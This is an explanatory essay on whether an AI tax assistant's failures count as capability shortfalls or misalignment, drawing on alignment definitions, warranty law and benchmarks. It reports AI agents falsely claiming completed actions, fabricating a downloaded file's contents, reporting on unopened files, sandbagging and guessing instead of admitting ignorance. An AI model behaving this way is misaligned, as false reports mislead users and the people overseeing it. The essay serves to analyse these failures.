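# When a capability shortfall counts as an alignment failure

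## What is being asked, and which ideas does it need?

An AI product can fail at a job because it is unable to do it, or because it is able to but does something else. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people intend, often reserve the word "misalignment" for the second kind of failure. Courts that apply warranty law, the rules on what a seller promises about a product, instead ask whether the product did what the seller led the buyer to expect. A product that is unable to do the job its seller advertised therefore fails the courts' test but is not misaligned in the researchers' sense.

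Suppose a company sells a tax assistant that runs on a general-purpose model (an AI model that can do many kinds of task) licensed from another firm. The company's advertisements say the assistant can prepare and file small-business tax returns. A bakery owner subscribes, uploads a year of records and leaves the rest to the software. This can go wrong in four ways that matter here.

(a) The bakery's return depends on a tax rule that the model cannot apply, and the return contains a wrong figure. The company's engineers later try better prompts, worked examples and a short round of retraining, but the model still doesn't produce the right answer.

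(b) The return contains the same wrong figure. This time the engineers find that the model calculates the correct figure when they ask for every step of the official worksheet. In the owner's session, it skipped the calculation and produced a plausible guess.

(c) The return is correct, and the owner, pleased with it, asks the assistant what her bakery is worth. The assistant's valuation is far too low, and she uses it to set the price when she sells a half share to her brother. Nobody advertised the assistant as able to value businesses.

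(d) The assistant displays the message "Return filed". No return has reached the tax authority, and late-filing penalties begin to build up.

Similar products are on the market. In June 2026 the tax technology company Magnetic launched an AI agent that prepares US personal returns, with an accuracy guarantee for all of them, according to *Magnetic launches tax agent with accuracy guarantee* (Gaetano, 2026). In October Intuit launched a free federal filing service with AI tools for use before, during and after submission, according to *Intuit launches Credit Karma Tax with free federal filing* (Bacudo, 2026). Ryan Costello, a former US congressman who now runs a policy consultancy, complained in a Bloomberg Government opinion piece, *IRS Standards on AI and Tax Preparation Would Protect Businesses* (2026), that software companies promote such tools while passing liability to their clients.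 When the software makes an error, he wrote, the business owner faces the audit and the fines.

### Capability and alignment

A capability is an ability to do a task. A latent capability does not show by default, but better prompts or light training can bring it out. A capability shortfall is a failure at a task that the system cannot do even after such efforts. Variant (a) is a capability shortfall, and in variant (b) the capability was latent.

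Researchers have measured the difference in tax filing. *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) divides filing into collecting the documents, entering the information into software, and calculating the completed return. It tests models only on the calculation, using 51 invented personal returns with all the necessary inputs supplied. The best model of July 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, got every checked line right on about 32% of the returns. Some of the errors were small and easy to miss. For a head of household with $26,000 of taxable income, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 used the tax bracket percentages to calculate a tax of $2,789. The official instructions require taxpayers at that income to use a lookup table, which gives $2,792.

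Models have since improved a great deal, though how much depends on how people use them. Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law and Order*, ran newer models on the same benchmark. When they asked OpenAI's GPT-6 for the completed return directly, it got 38% of returns exactly right, and web search raised that to 66%. When GPT-6 instead translated the tax forms and instructions into a program in a single pass, and the program did the arithmetic, it got 95% right. The score reached 100% when GPT-6 could also test the program on example returns and fix mistakes. The small model Qwen 3.6 8B scored 0% with every program-writing method they tried.

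The GPT-6 results illustrate variant (b) fairly well. The model had the ability, but a plain request for the answer usually failed to bring it out. The small model is closer to variant (a), but it isn't a confirmed case because Han and colleagues did not retrain it to see whether its score would change. It also got about 55% of the individual cells right but no complete return fully right, so a model can be unable to do a whole task and still be competent at much of it. The benchmark covers personal returns, some with self-employment income, so none of these scores directly applies to a company's return.

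Alignment is, roughly, the property of using the abilities one has in the way people want. In *What is the alignment problem?*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike says that a system is capable if it could do the intended task, and aligned if it does the task "as well as it could". Researchers disagree about the precise definition, and the differences matter. Leike also points out that capability and alignment problems can be hard to tell apart from outside. If a customer service representative does not answer a question, the caller cannot easily know whether the representative lacks the answer or has orders to withhold it. The bakery owner has the same difficulty with variants (a) and (b), because she sees only one wrong figure.

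"Misalignment" has a looser meaning in everyday use. In the *Fortune* article *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*, Nolan (2026) defines it as a model's behaviour diverging from what its designers or users "actually intended". One of her examples is a story from the computer scientist Stuart Russell about a user who asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to check and fix 80 files. The tool produced a full report on all 80 but had opened only 11 of them.

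There is also systematic evidence for the pattern in that anecdote and in variant (d). Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 simulated customer-service sessions with eight AI models and compared each agent's closing message with the state of the database. In 45% of the failed airline sessions and 47% of the failed retail ones, the agent claimed to have completed an action, such as a refund, that had not taken place. The share was 3% in a telecom setting where the simulated customer could check the result independently. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes a more elaborate case, in which an agent without a working download tool made up the file's contents, saved it and reported success.

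Advani's figure counts mismatches between message and database without separating simple mistakes about what happened from something closer to deception. Variant (d) has the same ambiguity. It also contains two failures, which can have different causes. The return may not have reached the tax authority because the system had no working connection to it, which is an ordinary inability. The message "Return filed" is a second failure, and arguably the worse one for the owner, because it removes her reason to check.

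### Developer, deployer and user

Every variant involves three parties. The developer is the organisation that trains the AI model. The deployer is the organisation that offers the model to users for a particular purpose, here the company that sells the tax assistant. The user is the bakery owner. One organisation can be both developer and deployer, as when a laboratory sells a chatbot that runs on its own model.

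The owner buys more than the model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an AI model, the program that processes inputs, from an AI system, which combines one or more models with other components such as a chat interface. In the example, the developer supplies the model, and the deployer builds the system and writes the advertisements. The distinction matters for blame. Given the results of Han and colleagues, a deployer who passes on GPT-6's direct answers and a deployer who has the same model write and run a program would be selling products of very different quality, even though the developer had done nothing different.

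An advertisement is one kind of claim of purpose, which is anything in a product's advertising, name, instructions or design that shows users what job it does. A similar concept in the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, is a system's "intended purpose", which Article 3 defines as the use for which its provider intends it, as specified in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The Act uses a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for uses outside that purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. Variant (c) may well be such a use, because a business owner who trusts an assistant with her taxes will sooner or later ask it another financial question.

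Under the Act, the company that sells the tax assistant is a "provider" and the bakery is a "deployer". Providers include companies that have an AI system developed and sell it under their own name. A deployer is anyone who uses a system under their own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity.

### The law that can respond

When the assistant fails, the owner or a public authority can turn to three branches of law. The examples below come from the United States.

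Contract law, which includes warranty, is about whether the buyer got what the seller promised. The bakery owner paid for an assistant that prepares and files returns, and her complaint is against the company that sold it. She doesn't have to show that anybody was careless.

Tort law concerns whether a defective product or someone's carelessness injured a person or damaged their property. The injured person need not have bought anything. For purely financial losses, such as a tax penalty, US courts often limit a buyer to contract claims, so tort law is an awkward fit for much of what can go wrong with a tax return.

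Consumer protection law is about whether a business misled the public. A regulator can usually bring a case without waiting for a customer to sue. In the US, that regulator is often the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). According to its guide to warranty law for businesses, a warranty that promises a service the company could not provide is deceptive and unlawful, just like one the company never meant to honour.

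Warranties come in three kinds. All three are based mainly on the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute on sales and other commercial dealings that US states have enacted with some variations.

An express warranty is a seller's statement of fact, promise or description that becomes part of the bargain and that the product must match. Minnesota enacted the standard wording as *Express Warranties by Affirmation, Promise, Description, Sample*. In the example, the company's statement about preparing and filing small-business tax returns is the obvious candidate for an express warranty.

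The other two kinds are implied, meaning the law adds them to a sale even though nobody stated them. The code drafters' *Comments to Official Text*, which Hawaii's legislature reprints, explain that an express warranty rests on the individual bargain, while an implied one arises from a common situation and needs no particular words.

Merchantability is the implied promise that goods are fit for their ordinary purposes. The FTC gives shoppers the example that "a toaster will toast".

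A seller gives an implied warranty of fitness for a particular purpose when it has reason to know the buyer's specific purpose and that the buyer is relying on its judgment. In the FTC's example, a customer asks for a washing machine that can take 15 pounds of laundry and buys the model the shop recommends. If the machine can take only 10 pounds, the shop has broken this warranty, even though the machine washes clothes well. Variant (c) would look different if the bakery owner had first asked the company's sales staff whether the assistant could value a business, and they had said yes.

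A disclaimer is a contract term or notice by which a seller tries to exclude such a promise or limit what it owes if the product fails. The usual phrases are "as is" and "with all faults". Suppose the tax assistant's terms of service, which the owner accepted with a click, contain one of these phrases. According to the FTC's guide, most states, but not all, allow a seller to disclaim the implied warranties on consumer products in this way if the notice is conspicuous. Even a valid disclaimer applies only within its own branch of law. A shop that sells a dangerous oven "as is" may still be liable under tort law to the person it burns.

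The FTC's examples leave out whether the product could have done its job, which is the one fact that separates variant (a) from variant (b). An oven that does not heat is unfit for sale as an oven, whether or not it could have heated under other settings. An alignment researcher who follows Leike's definitions would first need to find out whether the system could have done the task. Two questions remain about the tax assistant. Is variant (a), where the model could not have got the return right whatever anyone tried, a form of misalignment? And what should the company be obliged to do because it claims the assistant can prepare and file small-business tax returns?

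## Do alignment researchers count inability as misalignment?

Researchers who define alignment narrowly do not count inability as misalignment. For them, a system can be perfectly aligned and still be unable to do a task. Others, including some AI companies at times, use "misalignment" broadly enough to cover almost any disappointing output.

### Trying to do what the operator wants

The usual reference for the narrow view is a 2018 blog post by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, which calls an AI system aligned with its operator H if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". Christiano compares such a system to a human assistant who is trying as hard as possible to help. The assistant may misunderstand an instruction, overlook a side effect or be wrong about H's preferences, and still be aligned. Teaching the assistant more would improve the work without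 making the assistant more aligned, because the definition concerns motives, not knowledge or ability. Christiano later settled on the name "intent alignment" for this property.

Christiano gives the example of an assistant that buys apples because it believes H likes them, when H actually prefers oranges. He calls this behaviour aligned because the assistant is trying to do "what H wants" and is wrong only about what that is.

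An aligned assistant would also have to decide whether to ask H about the fruit. It would weigh how much the choice matters, how confident it is and how annoying the question would be, and it could get this wrong too. The same reasoning applies to the bakery owner's tax return. Suppose the model cannot apply a tax rule but has some sign that its figure is unreliable. A system trying to do what she wants would usually warn her, since a wrong return is expensive and a warning takes almost no effort. So under Christiano's definition, inability excuses the wrong figure but doesn't automatically excuse the lack of a warning.

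Christiano gives two reasons for leaving competence out of his definition. A broader definition would include many subproblems that he considers much less urgent, and those subproblems probably need quite different techniques. He concedes that a broader definition "would also be defensible". He has no strong view on whether the problem of motives should be called "alignment", but he thinks it needs its own name. Both reasons concern how to divide up research, so they have no bearing on what to call a product that fails its buyer.

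He also calls his definition "extremely imprecise", because it is unclear what it means for an AI system to try to do something. He thinks it is a mistake to equate a system's motive with the objective its training optimised, since evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness and it would be wrong to call that their motive. The question of alignment may have no meaning for a system so weak that it can't recognise its operator.

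Some researchers who replied to the post welcomed the split between motivation and competence. Others doubted that it matches the split between urgent and less urgent problems. One objected that it classes crucial work as competence, including helping people understand their own values and protecting those values from manipulation. This critic felt that merely using Christiano's vocabulary implied agreement with his priorities.

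Another critic found the definition too weak. A system might infer people's wishes from their behaviour, make bad assumptions about how people behave, and get those wishes entirely wrong. It would still be trying to do what they want, but it might carry out a sophisticated and catastrophic plan on their behalf. The critic asked where being wrong about the user's wishes ends and pursuing something unrelated begins. A defender of the definition answered that such a catastrophe is possible but less likely than one from a system that has other goals. This argument was about powerful systems and very large mistakes. It doesn't settle how to classify a wrong figure on a tax return, although the critic's question is fair there too.

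### Doing the task as well as it could

In *What is the alignment problem?*, Jan Leike writes that when a system doesn't do the intended task, the cause is always a capability problem, an alignment problem or both. Under his definitions, which do not mention motives, the system has an alignment problem if it could have done the task better than it did.

The two definitions can therefore disagree about the same failure. If a system can do a task but makes an unintentional mistake, Christiano would call it aligned, while Leike's wording, taken literally, makes it misaligned. Leike's definition doesn't require knowing what a machine is trying to do, but it does require proof that the system could have done the task, which he admits is very hard to get. He points to OpenAI's analysis of its coding model Codex as one attempt to get it.

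A "could have" test also applies to software that nobody thinks has motives. One alignment researcher has argued that a map application has an alignment problem if it fails to give the result the user wanted when, in some sense, it could have, even if the only cause is a bad user interface. On this view, the core problem is the same in a map application and a superintelligent machine, but the amount of damage differs. A deployer could then create misalignment by writing a poor prompt. Variant (b) may be such a case, because the company could have built the engineers' request for every worksheet step into its product.

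Leike also separates explicit intentions, such as an instruction to summarise a text, from the many implicit ones that people don't bother to state. His examples of implicit intentions include that the model should not make things up. The bakery owner never told the assistant not to guess, but she surely intended that it wouldn't.

### Whose intentions count?

Both definitions depend on somebody's wishes. Christiano refers to an "operator", and Leike to whatever "the human" wanted the system to do. A tax assistant has at least three candidates for that role: the model's developer, the company that sells the assistant and the bakery owner.

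Whether a system counts as misaligned can depend on whose intentions it is judged against. Leike's everyday examples of misalignment include the advertisement that people have to watch before a music video. The viewer doesn't want it, but the video site is doing exactly what its owner wants. A reader made this objection under Leike's article, and argued that the first question should be whose intentions a system was really designed to serve. *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a misaligned system as one with a propensity to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users, specific communities or society as a whole, and leaves it to context which of these applies.

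OpenAI has a more definite answer for its own models. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is the company's public description of how its models should behave, and it ranks instructions by authority. OpenAI's rules come first, then the instructions of the business that builds a product on the model, then the user's. (OpenAI calls that business the "developer". In the tax example it is the deployer.)

The ranking covers instructions in the document itself and in the messages that the model receives. If the tax company tells the model in its standing instructions to prepare and file small-business returns, that job becomes part of what the model should do. The ranking does not cover a promise that the company only advertises on its website.

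Neither Christiano nor Leike discusses whether a deployer's advertising can determine the intended task. It could do so indirectly, since the owner wants the assistant to file her return partly because the company told her it would. Even then, variant (a), in which the model cannot apply the tax rule at all, would not count as misalignment, because the advertisement would determine only which task the system should attempt. Christiano would still ask whether the system tried, and Leike whether it did as well as it could.

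### When any bad output counts

*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes three ideals that researchers pursue under the name "AI alignment". One is to prevent very capable AI systems from taking control away from people. The phrase "AI alignment" comes from research on this danger around 2016. Another ideal is to keep AI systems from creating or worsening harmful social trends, such as racial bias in policing.

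The remaining ideal, which Jha and her co-authors call Task Reliability, makes inability a form of misalignment. A system is aligned if it does what people want it to do, and misaligned insofar as its outputs fall short of "the maximally competent outputs" in any respect. They offer this definition as a description of how many people already use the word, not as a recommendation. Their most prominent example is the 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. The paper notes that language models can produce text that is untruthful, toxic or unhelpful, and concludes that such models "are not aligned with their users". Leike, who worked on InstructGPT, admits in a footnote that he has lumped alignment and capability together in the past.

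Jha and colleagues argue that using "alignment" with mixed meanings causes practical problems. Work that stops models from stating falsehoods as fact is progress for anyone worried about incompetent systems, but a researcher worried about a takeover may object to it because it could make a system with bad goals more competent. The EU AI Act refers to "alignment with human intent" without separating these meanings, so an official who demanded an alignment audit would have no clear basis for deciding what the auditors should test.

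Outcome-based definitions go further than Task Reliability because they cover a system's effects as well as the quality of its output. Some researchers speak of "outcome alignment" when an AI system's effects in the world match what is good, or what people want. This definition is attractive because people ultimately care about outcomes. But users of the term acknowledge that it doesn't separate alignment work from capability work, since anything that makes a system better at its job will tend to improve outcomes.

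Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, objects to inferring misalignment from outcomes alone, because an aligned system can cause harm by accident and a misaligned one may cause none by luck. People can also decide after the event what was intended, which lets them call almost any bad result "unintended" and use misalignment as a catch-all explanation for failure. Großmann would specify the intention in advance, and compares this to negligence law, which judges an act by what was knowable at the time.

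Part of this objection is weak in the bakery owner's case. Everyone knew from the start that she wanted a correct return, so nobody has to reconstruct her intention afterwards. The rest still applies, because the wrong figure alone doesn't show whether the model lacked the ability, made a slip or was doing something other than what she asked.

### How AI laboratories use the word

Some researchers use "misalignment" narrowly. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), for example, reserves the term for cases where a system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, and puts mistakes in a separate category.

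OpenAI classifies misunderstandings differently. Its Model Spec lists "misaligned goals" and "execution errors" as separate risks. An assistant makes an execution error when it understands the task but gets it wrong, for example by giving an incorrect medication dose. Misaligned goals include misunderstandings. OpenAI's example is a user who asks the assistant to "clean up my desktop" and loses all the files. Christiano says an aligned assistant can misunderstand an instruction, so he and OpenAI would classify the apples differently. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, calls the scheme reasonable but "misaligned goals" too broad, because it covers several different reasons a model might do the wrong thing.

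The Model Spec also has a rule that the assistant should be explicit when an instruction is beyond its capabilities. In variant (a), failing to apply the tax rule would not violate this requirement, but handing over a finished return without comment probably would, at least if the model could tell that it was unable to apply the tax rule.

OpenAI, however, counts competence when it measures how well its models follow the Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a set of 596 test prompts, on which GPT-4o complied 72% of the time and GPT-5 Thinking 89%. Some increase was to be expected because OpenAI had changed the Model Spec since training the older models, but Guo and Wolfe also see "genuine alignment improvements", which they credit to work on factuality and problem solving as well as on safety. On the prompts about doing the best work, the gap between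 the two models was almost 30 percentage points. A model can evidently score higher by becoming more capable, so this measure is much closer to Task Reliability than to Christiano.

Other parts of OpenAI use "misalignment" for something more specific. The *Misalignment monitoring* documentation describes an automatic check on whether an agent has properly interpreted the user's instructions when it handles sensitive data or makes destructive changes. In September 2026 the company published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of "unexpected or concerning model behavior". Großmann cites this framework as an example of a definition that covers unauthorised, deceptive or otherwise unintended behaviour, whether or not it causes harm.

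Researchers at OpenAI also use bad outcomes to find possible misalignment. They have AI models search past ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood got worse, and then judge whether ChatGPT did anything misaligned that might explain it. The change in mood prompts the review, but the judgment depends on what ChatGPT did. This is a sensible way to learn from outcomes that avoids Großmann's objection.

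### Competence trust and alignment trust

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of user trust. Competence trust is trust that an assistant has the skills and capabilities to do "what it is supposed or expected to do". Alignment trust is trust that the assistant, its developer or both have the right motives and commitments towards the user.

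Gabriel and his co-authors say that people trust an AI system's competence too much partly because marketing exaggerates its capabilities. They consider this excess trust especially risky when people use an assistant for something they have no expertise in, such as managing their finances. The bakery owner fits the description well, since she bought the assistant to avoid working out the tax rules herself.

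Alignment trust is misplaced when, for example, a user thinks of an assistant as a friend who books holidays to suit her, but the company has designed it to favour airlines and hotels that pay. The assistant could still be excellent at booking holidays. Alignment trust can also be misplaced because of a developer's mistake. A developer might train a medical assistant on forum posts by people without medical expertise, and it would then give advice that sounds convincing but is unsafe. Gabriel and colleagues treat this as misalignment because the assistant does not do what its developer wanted, though the patient might well see it as incompetence.

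Users can also trust or distrust the company that sells an assistant. If the company knowingly advertises a job that the assistant cannot do, it would seem to betray users' alignment trust in the company, even if the model has no bad motive. Gabriel and colleagues want developers to publish evidence for their claims about what an assistant can do. They argue that with good enough evidence, users would hardly need to trust the developer.

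There is some evidence that users themselves distinguish between an assistant's ability and its motives. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026) examines how people judged an assistant built into an online platform. Their trust in its ability was closely related to how intelligent they thought it was. After the researchers accounted for perceived intelligence, the extra trust among users who saw the assistant as more like a person was trust that it cared about their interests. These associations don't show that a friendlier design would cause people to trust an assistant's motives, but they do suggest that a user can be reassured about one quality without learning anything about the other.

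### The four variants, sorted

The table applies the definitions to the four ways the tax assistant can fail. Several entries depend on facts about the system that the owner could not discover.

| Definition | (a) Cannot apply the tax rule | (b) Could calculate the figure but guesses | (c) Values the bakery far too low | (d) Displays "Return filed" when nothing was filed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano: is it trying to do what the operator wants? | Aligned, if it was trying | Depends on why it guessed | Aligned, if it was trying | Misaligned if it knew the message was false |
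| *What is the alignment problem?*: did it do the task as well as it could? | Capability problem | Misaligned | Misaligned only if it could have done better | Misaligned if it could have reported the truth |
| *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*: did it knowingly cause harm against the developer's intent? | Mistake | Mistake, unless it knew the guess would do harm | Mistake | Misaligned if it knew the message would do harm |
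| OpenAI's Model Spec: did it understand the task? | Execution error | Execution error, unless it misread the request | Execution error | Breaks the rule on admitting inability, if it knew |
| Task Reliability and outcome-based definitions | Misaligned | Misaligned | Misaligned | Misaligned |

The narrow definitions treat variant (b) differently. Leike's test gives a clear answer because the engineers have shown that the model could calculate the figure. Their discovery doesn't settle the case under Christiano's definition, which depends on whether the model was trying to do what the owner wanted. If it guessed because nothing in her request made it use the worksheet, the guess looks like an honest error. But if its training taught it to produce returns that look complete whether or not they are correct, it was arguably not trying to do what she wanted. OpenAI's categories do not depend on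 latent capability, so variants (a) and (b) fall into the same one.

Whether variant (d) counts as misalignment depends on what information the assistant had when it displayed the message. If another program wrongly confirmed the filing, the assistant passed on an error in good faith. If the assistant received a failure notice, or never attempted the filing, the message is misaligned under most of the definitions in the table. The company's logs might show which of these happened, but the owner sees only the message.

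In variant (c), the company advertised no promise, which could decide a warranty claim in court but doesn't affect any entry in the table. The owner asked for a valuation, so a valuation was the intended task, and it still would have been if the company had promised accurate valuations on its home page.

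## How can one tell whether a system could not do a task or merely did not?

Leike admits that inability and misalignment are hard to tell apart, but the Codex analysis he points to contains a usable test. The test is in an appendix to *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which Leike co-wrote. Codex was an early OpenAI language model trained to write programs using public code from GitHub.

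### The Codex test

Chen and colleagues call a system misaligned if it "chooses" not to do a task it is capable of, and "just incompetent" if it lacks the ability. They thought it unclear how far a language model has intentions at all, so they looked for conditions that an experimenter could check. On their account, a model is misaligned if it produces output B in a case where the user would prefer output A, and

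- it is capable of producing A, and
- it is capable of telling cases where the user wants A from cases where the user wants B.

A model's failure counts as misalignment only if the model can tell which output the user wants, a requirement that is easy to overlook. For example, a programming teacher may want faulty code for students to correct. A model that couldn't distinguish the teacher's request from an ordinary one might give everyone faulty code. That would be incompetence, even if the model could write perfect programs.

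A model counts as capable of a task if it has the ability, even if it doesn't normally show it. An experimenter can demonstrate the ability directly by getting the model to do the task. This may involve better prompts, fine-tuning (further training) on much less data than the original training used, changes to the model's internal workings, or any other technique that brings out an ability without adding a new one. An experimenter can also demonstrate the ability indirectly by showing that the model can do another task that requires it. For example, a model that reliably finds other people's mistakes with a tax rule can presumably apply the rule, even if it gets the rule wrong when it prepares a return.

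Chen and colleagues used the test on code with bugs. They took 30 programming problems and wrote a subtly faulty solution to each, with mistakes such as a wrong character or a count that was off by one. Then they gave Codex 158 problems to solve, each preceded by three examples with correct solutions, three with faulty solutions, or no examples. Some prompts also contained an instruction to write correct code even if the previous code had bugs.

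Codex wrote worse code when shown faulty examples than when shown correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. Telling it to write correct code helped only a little. Even with no examples, Codex did significantly worse than it was capable of.

The results after correct examples showed that Codex could write better code. To argue that it could also tell what the user wanted, Chen and colleagues assumed, without testing it, that a little fine-tuning would enable the model to detect the instruction to write correct code. They concluded that Codex was misaligned. In their view, it had learned to continue a text the way its training data would, so it continued confused code with more confused code.

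Chen and colleagues also worried that the faulty examples might have been so unlike the training data that the model could not write good code after seeing them. Researchers call this a robustness failure. They considered it unlikely to be a large factor, because GitHub contains plenty of poor code and they had chosen common bugs, which is a sensible argument but not a measurement of the effect.

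The worry applies well beyond Codex, because whether a system can do a task depends on how one describes the task. Han and colleagues found that GPT-6 can calculate a correct tax return when it writes and tests a program, but this doesn't establish whether it can do so when asked only for the finished return. An engineer could investigate by fine-tuning the model lightly on such requests. If its scores rose quickly, the ability was probably there already.

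### What a failed attempt proves

Chen and colleagues present their conditions as sufficient for capability, but not necessary. One success therefore shows that a model has an ability, but repeated failures don't rule out that a better prompt would have worked. Someone who had tried only direct requests would have greatly underestimated GPT-6's ability with tax returns. In variant (a), the engineers' failed efforts are good evidence that the model cannot apply the tax rule, and they would be better evidence if the engineers had tried many different methods. A model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging, and then even a skilled effort to bring out an ability could fail.

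With enough retraining, a company could also probably teach the model the missing rule, but this would add an ability instead of bringing out an existing one. Chen and colleagues require "a much smaller quantity of data" than the original training used, but they give no number. Language models are originally trained on so much text that a company could stay below that limit and still teach the model something new.

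The conditions also don't specify how often a model must succeed. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems in the standard version of its test with one attempt at each, and produced at least one working solution to 70.2% with 100 attempts at each. On one of the problems that Chen and colleagues print, a single attempt had a 0.5% chance of success. It seems generous to call the model capable of solving that problem, although it sometimes did. Programmers can run automatic tests to find the solution that works, but if the bakery owner received 100 different tax returns, one of them correct, she would have no way to pick it out.

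People are also likely to misjudge what a model can do if they reason from what a person could do. Chen and colleagues gave Codex instructions that chained together simple operations, such as changing a text to lowercase and then removing every third character. Each extra operation cut the success rate by a factor of roughly two to three, whereas a human programmer who can write a program for two such operations can write one for ten. So showing that a model can do each step of a tax return separately does not show that it can do the whole return.

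A system can be very good at one kind of task and weak at another that looks easier. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but finds it "extremely hard" to work out what the user wanted. He calls the model "pretty misaligned". By the Codex test, this failure shows misalignment only if the model could tell what users wanted and did something else. If it couldn't tell, the failure is a capability shortfall, however well the model does on other tasks.

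### Invented answers

Language models sometimes invent facts, which researchers call hallucination. Such answers are hard to classify because the model fails in two ways, by lacking a piece of knowledge and by answering anyway.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the lead author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

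Part of Kalai and colleagues' explanation concerns the initial training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. Nobody can work out a birthday from other facts, so a model can only learn it from the text. They show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, one should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage, even if the text contains no errors.

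On this explanation, later training does not cure the habit of guessing because developers compare models on benchmarks, most of which give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance, and the other gave partial credit at best.

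One proposal is to deduct points for wrong answers and to state the deduction in the instructions. If a model has probability *p* of being right and loses *k* points for a wrong answer, its expected score for answering is *p* − *k*(1 − *p*), while "I don't know" scores zero. The table gives the expected score for answering at three levels of confidence.

| Chance that the answer is right | No deduction | Deduction of 1 point | Deduction of 9 points |
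|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −6.00 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.40 | −2.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

If a benchmark deducts nothing for wrong answers, a model should answer even when it is probably wrong. A one-point deduction makes answering worthwhile only above 50% confidence, and a nine-point deduction only above 90%. In general, to encourage answers only above a confidence of *t*, a benchmark should deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. A high threshold seems right for a tax return that the owner will sign and send off. Web search helps with missing facts, but without a deduction, guessing still scores better than abstaining whenever the search fails to produce a confident answer.

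Like benchmarks, training on people's ratings of a model's answers creates this pressure. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. A model can then earn a higher reward for making up a plausible answer than for admitting that it does not know.

The Codex test helps to separate the two failures in the birthday example. If the date was not in the training text, no prompt will bring it out, and the missing knowledge is a capability shortfall. For the test, output A is "I don't know" and output B is an invented date. Any modern language model can produce A, and the instruction to answer only if it knew made the user's preference for A clear. The remaining question is whether the model could tell that it did not know the date.

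Some evidence suggests that models can often tell when they are likely to be wrong. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reviews research showing that larger models are reasonably good at judging how likely they are to be right on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Kalai and colleagues also cite work that found signals of uncertainty in models' internal activity. But a model that can judge its confidence on a multiple-choice test may not be able to do so when asked about an obscure tax rule. An invented answer is entirely a matter of incompetence if the model has no signal of its uncertainty, but if it has one and training has taught it to ignore it, the failure to admit ignorance is misalignment under the Codex test.

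### How often models guess

*AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a factual knowledge test from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Its "hallucination rate" measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it should have admitted that it did not know. The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and cases where the model declined to answer.

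Leading models differed widely on this measure in late 2026. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol 55%, both at maximum effort. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort had the lowest rates, both 4%.

A rate of 59% means that the model gave a wrong answer to 59% of the questions it did not get right, not that 59% of its answers were wrong. If a model gets 75 of 100 questions right, gets 15 wrong and declines 10, its rate is 15 out of 25, or 60%. A model that gets 30 right, gets 3 wrong and declines 67 has a rate of about 4%. The first model answers far more questions correctly, but users have more reason to check its answers because a larger share of them are wrong.

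The real results also show that knowledge and restraint are separate. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, 79%, followed by GPT-6.2 Astra. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, had a hallucination rate of just 8%. Claude Fable 5.2 also had the highest net score, 67, on a scale that rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as its description suggests, Claude Fable 5.2 answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. That would be more than half of those it did not get right, so even the model with the best overall result seems to guess a lot.

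A developer can reduce guessing without reducing knowledge. On an older set of questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the guessing rate at maximum effort fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. This makes it harder to argue that frequent guessing is unavoidable in a knowledgeable model. It doesn't prove that GPT-5.6 Sol had a latent ability to admit ignorance, because the comparison is between two different models.

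The numbers also depend heavily on the measure. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports OpenAI's own hallucination rates for the same two models as 12.2% and 4.2%. Both pairs of figures show an improvement, but an advertisement quoting 4.2% would give customers a very different impression from one quoting 51%.

### Is most incompetence really misalignment?

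Ozy Brennan's essay *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment* uses invented answers to argue that many of the stupid things AI systems do are signs of misalignment. Brennan is responding to people who say they don't worry about AI because it is so bad at things. A military drone might shoot a child because it cannot aim, or because every soldier in its training data wore a hat and it learned to shoot people with hats. Improving the second drone's aim would make it more dangerous.

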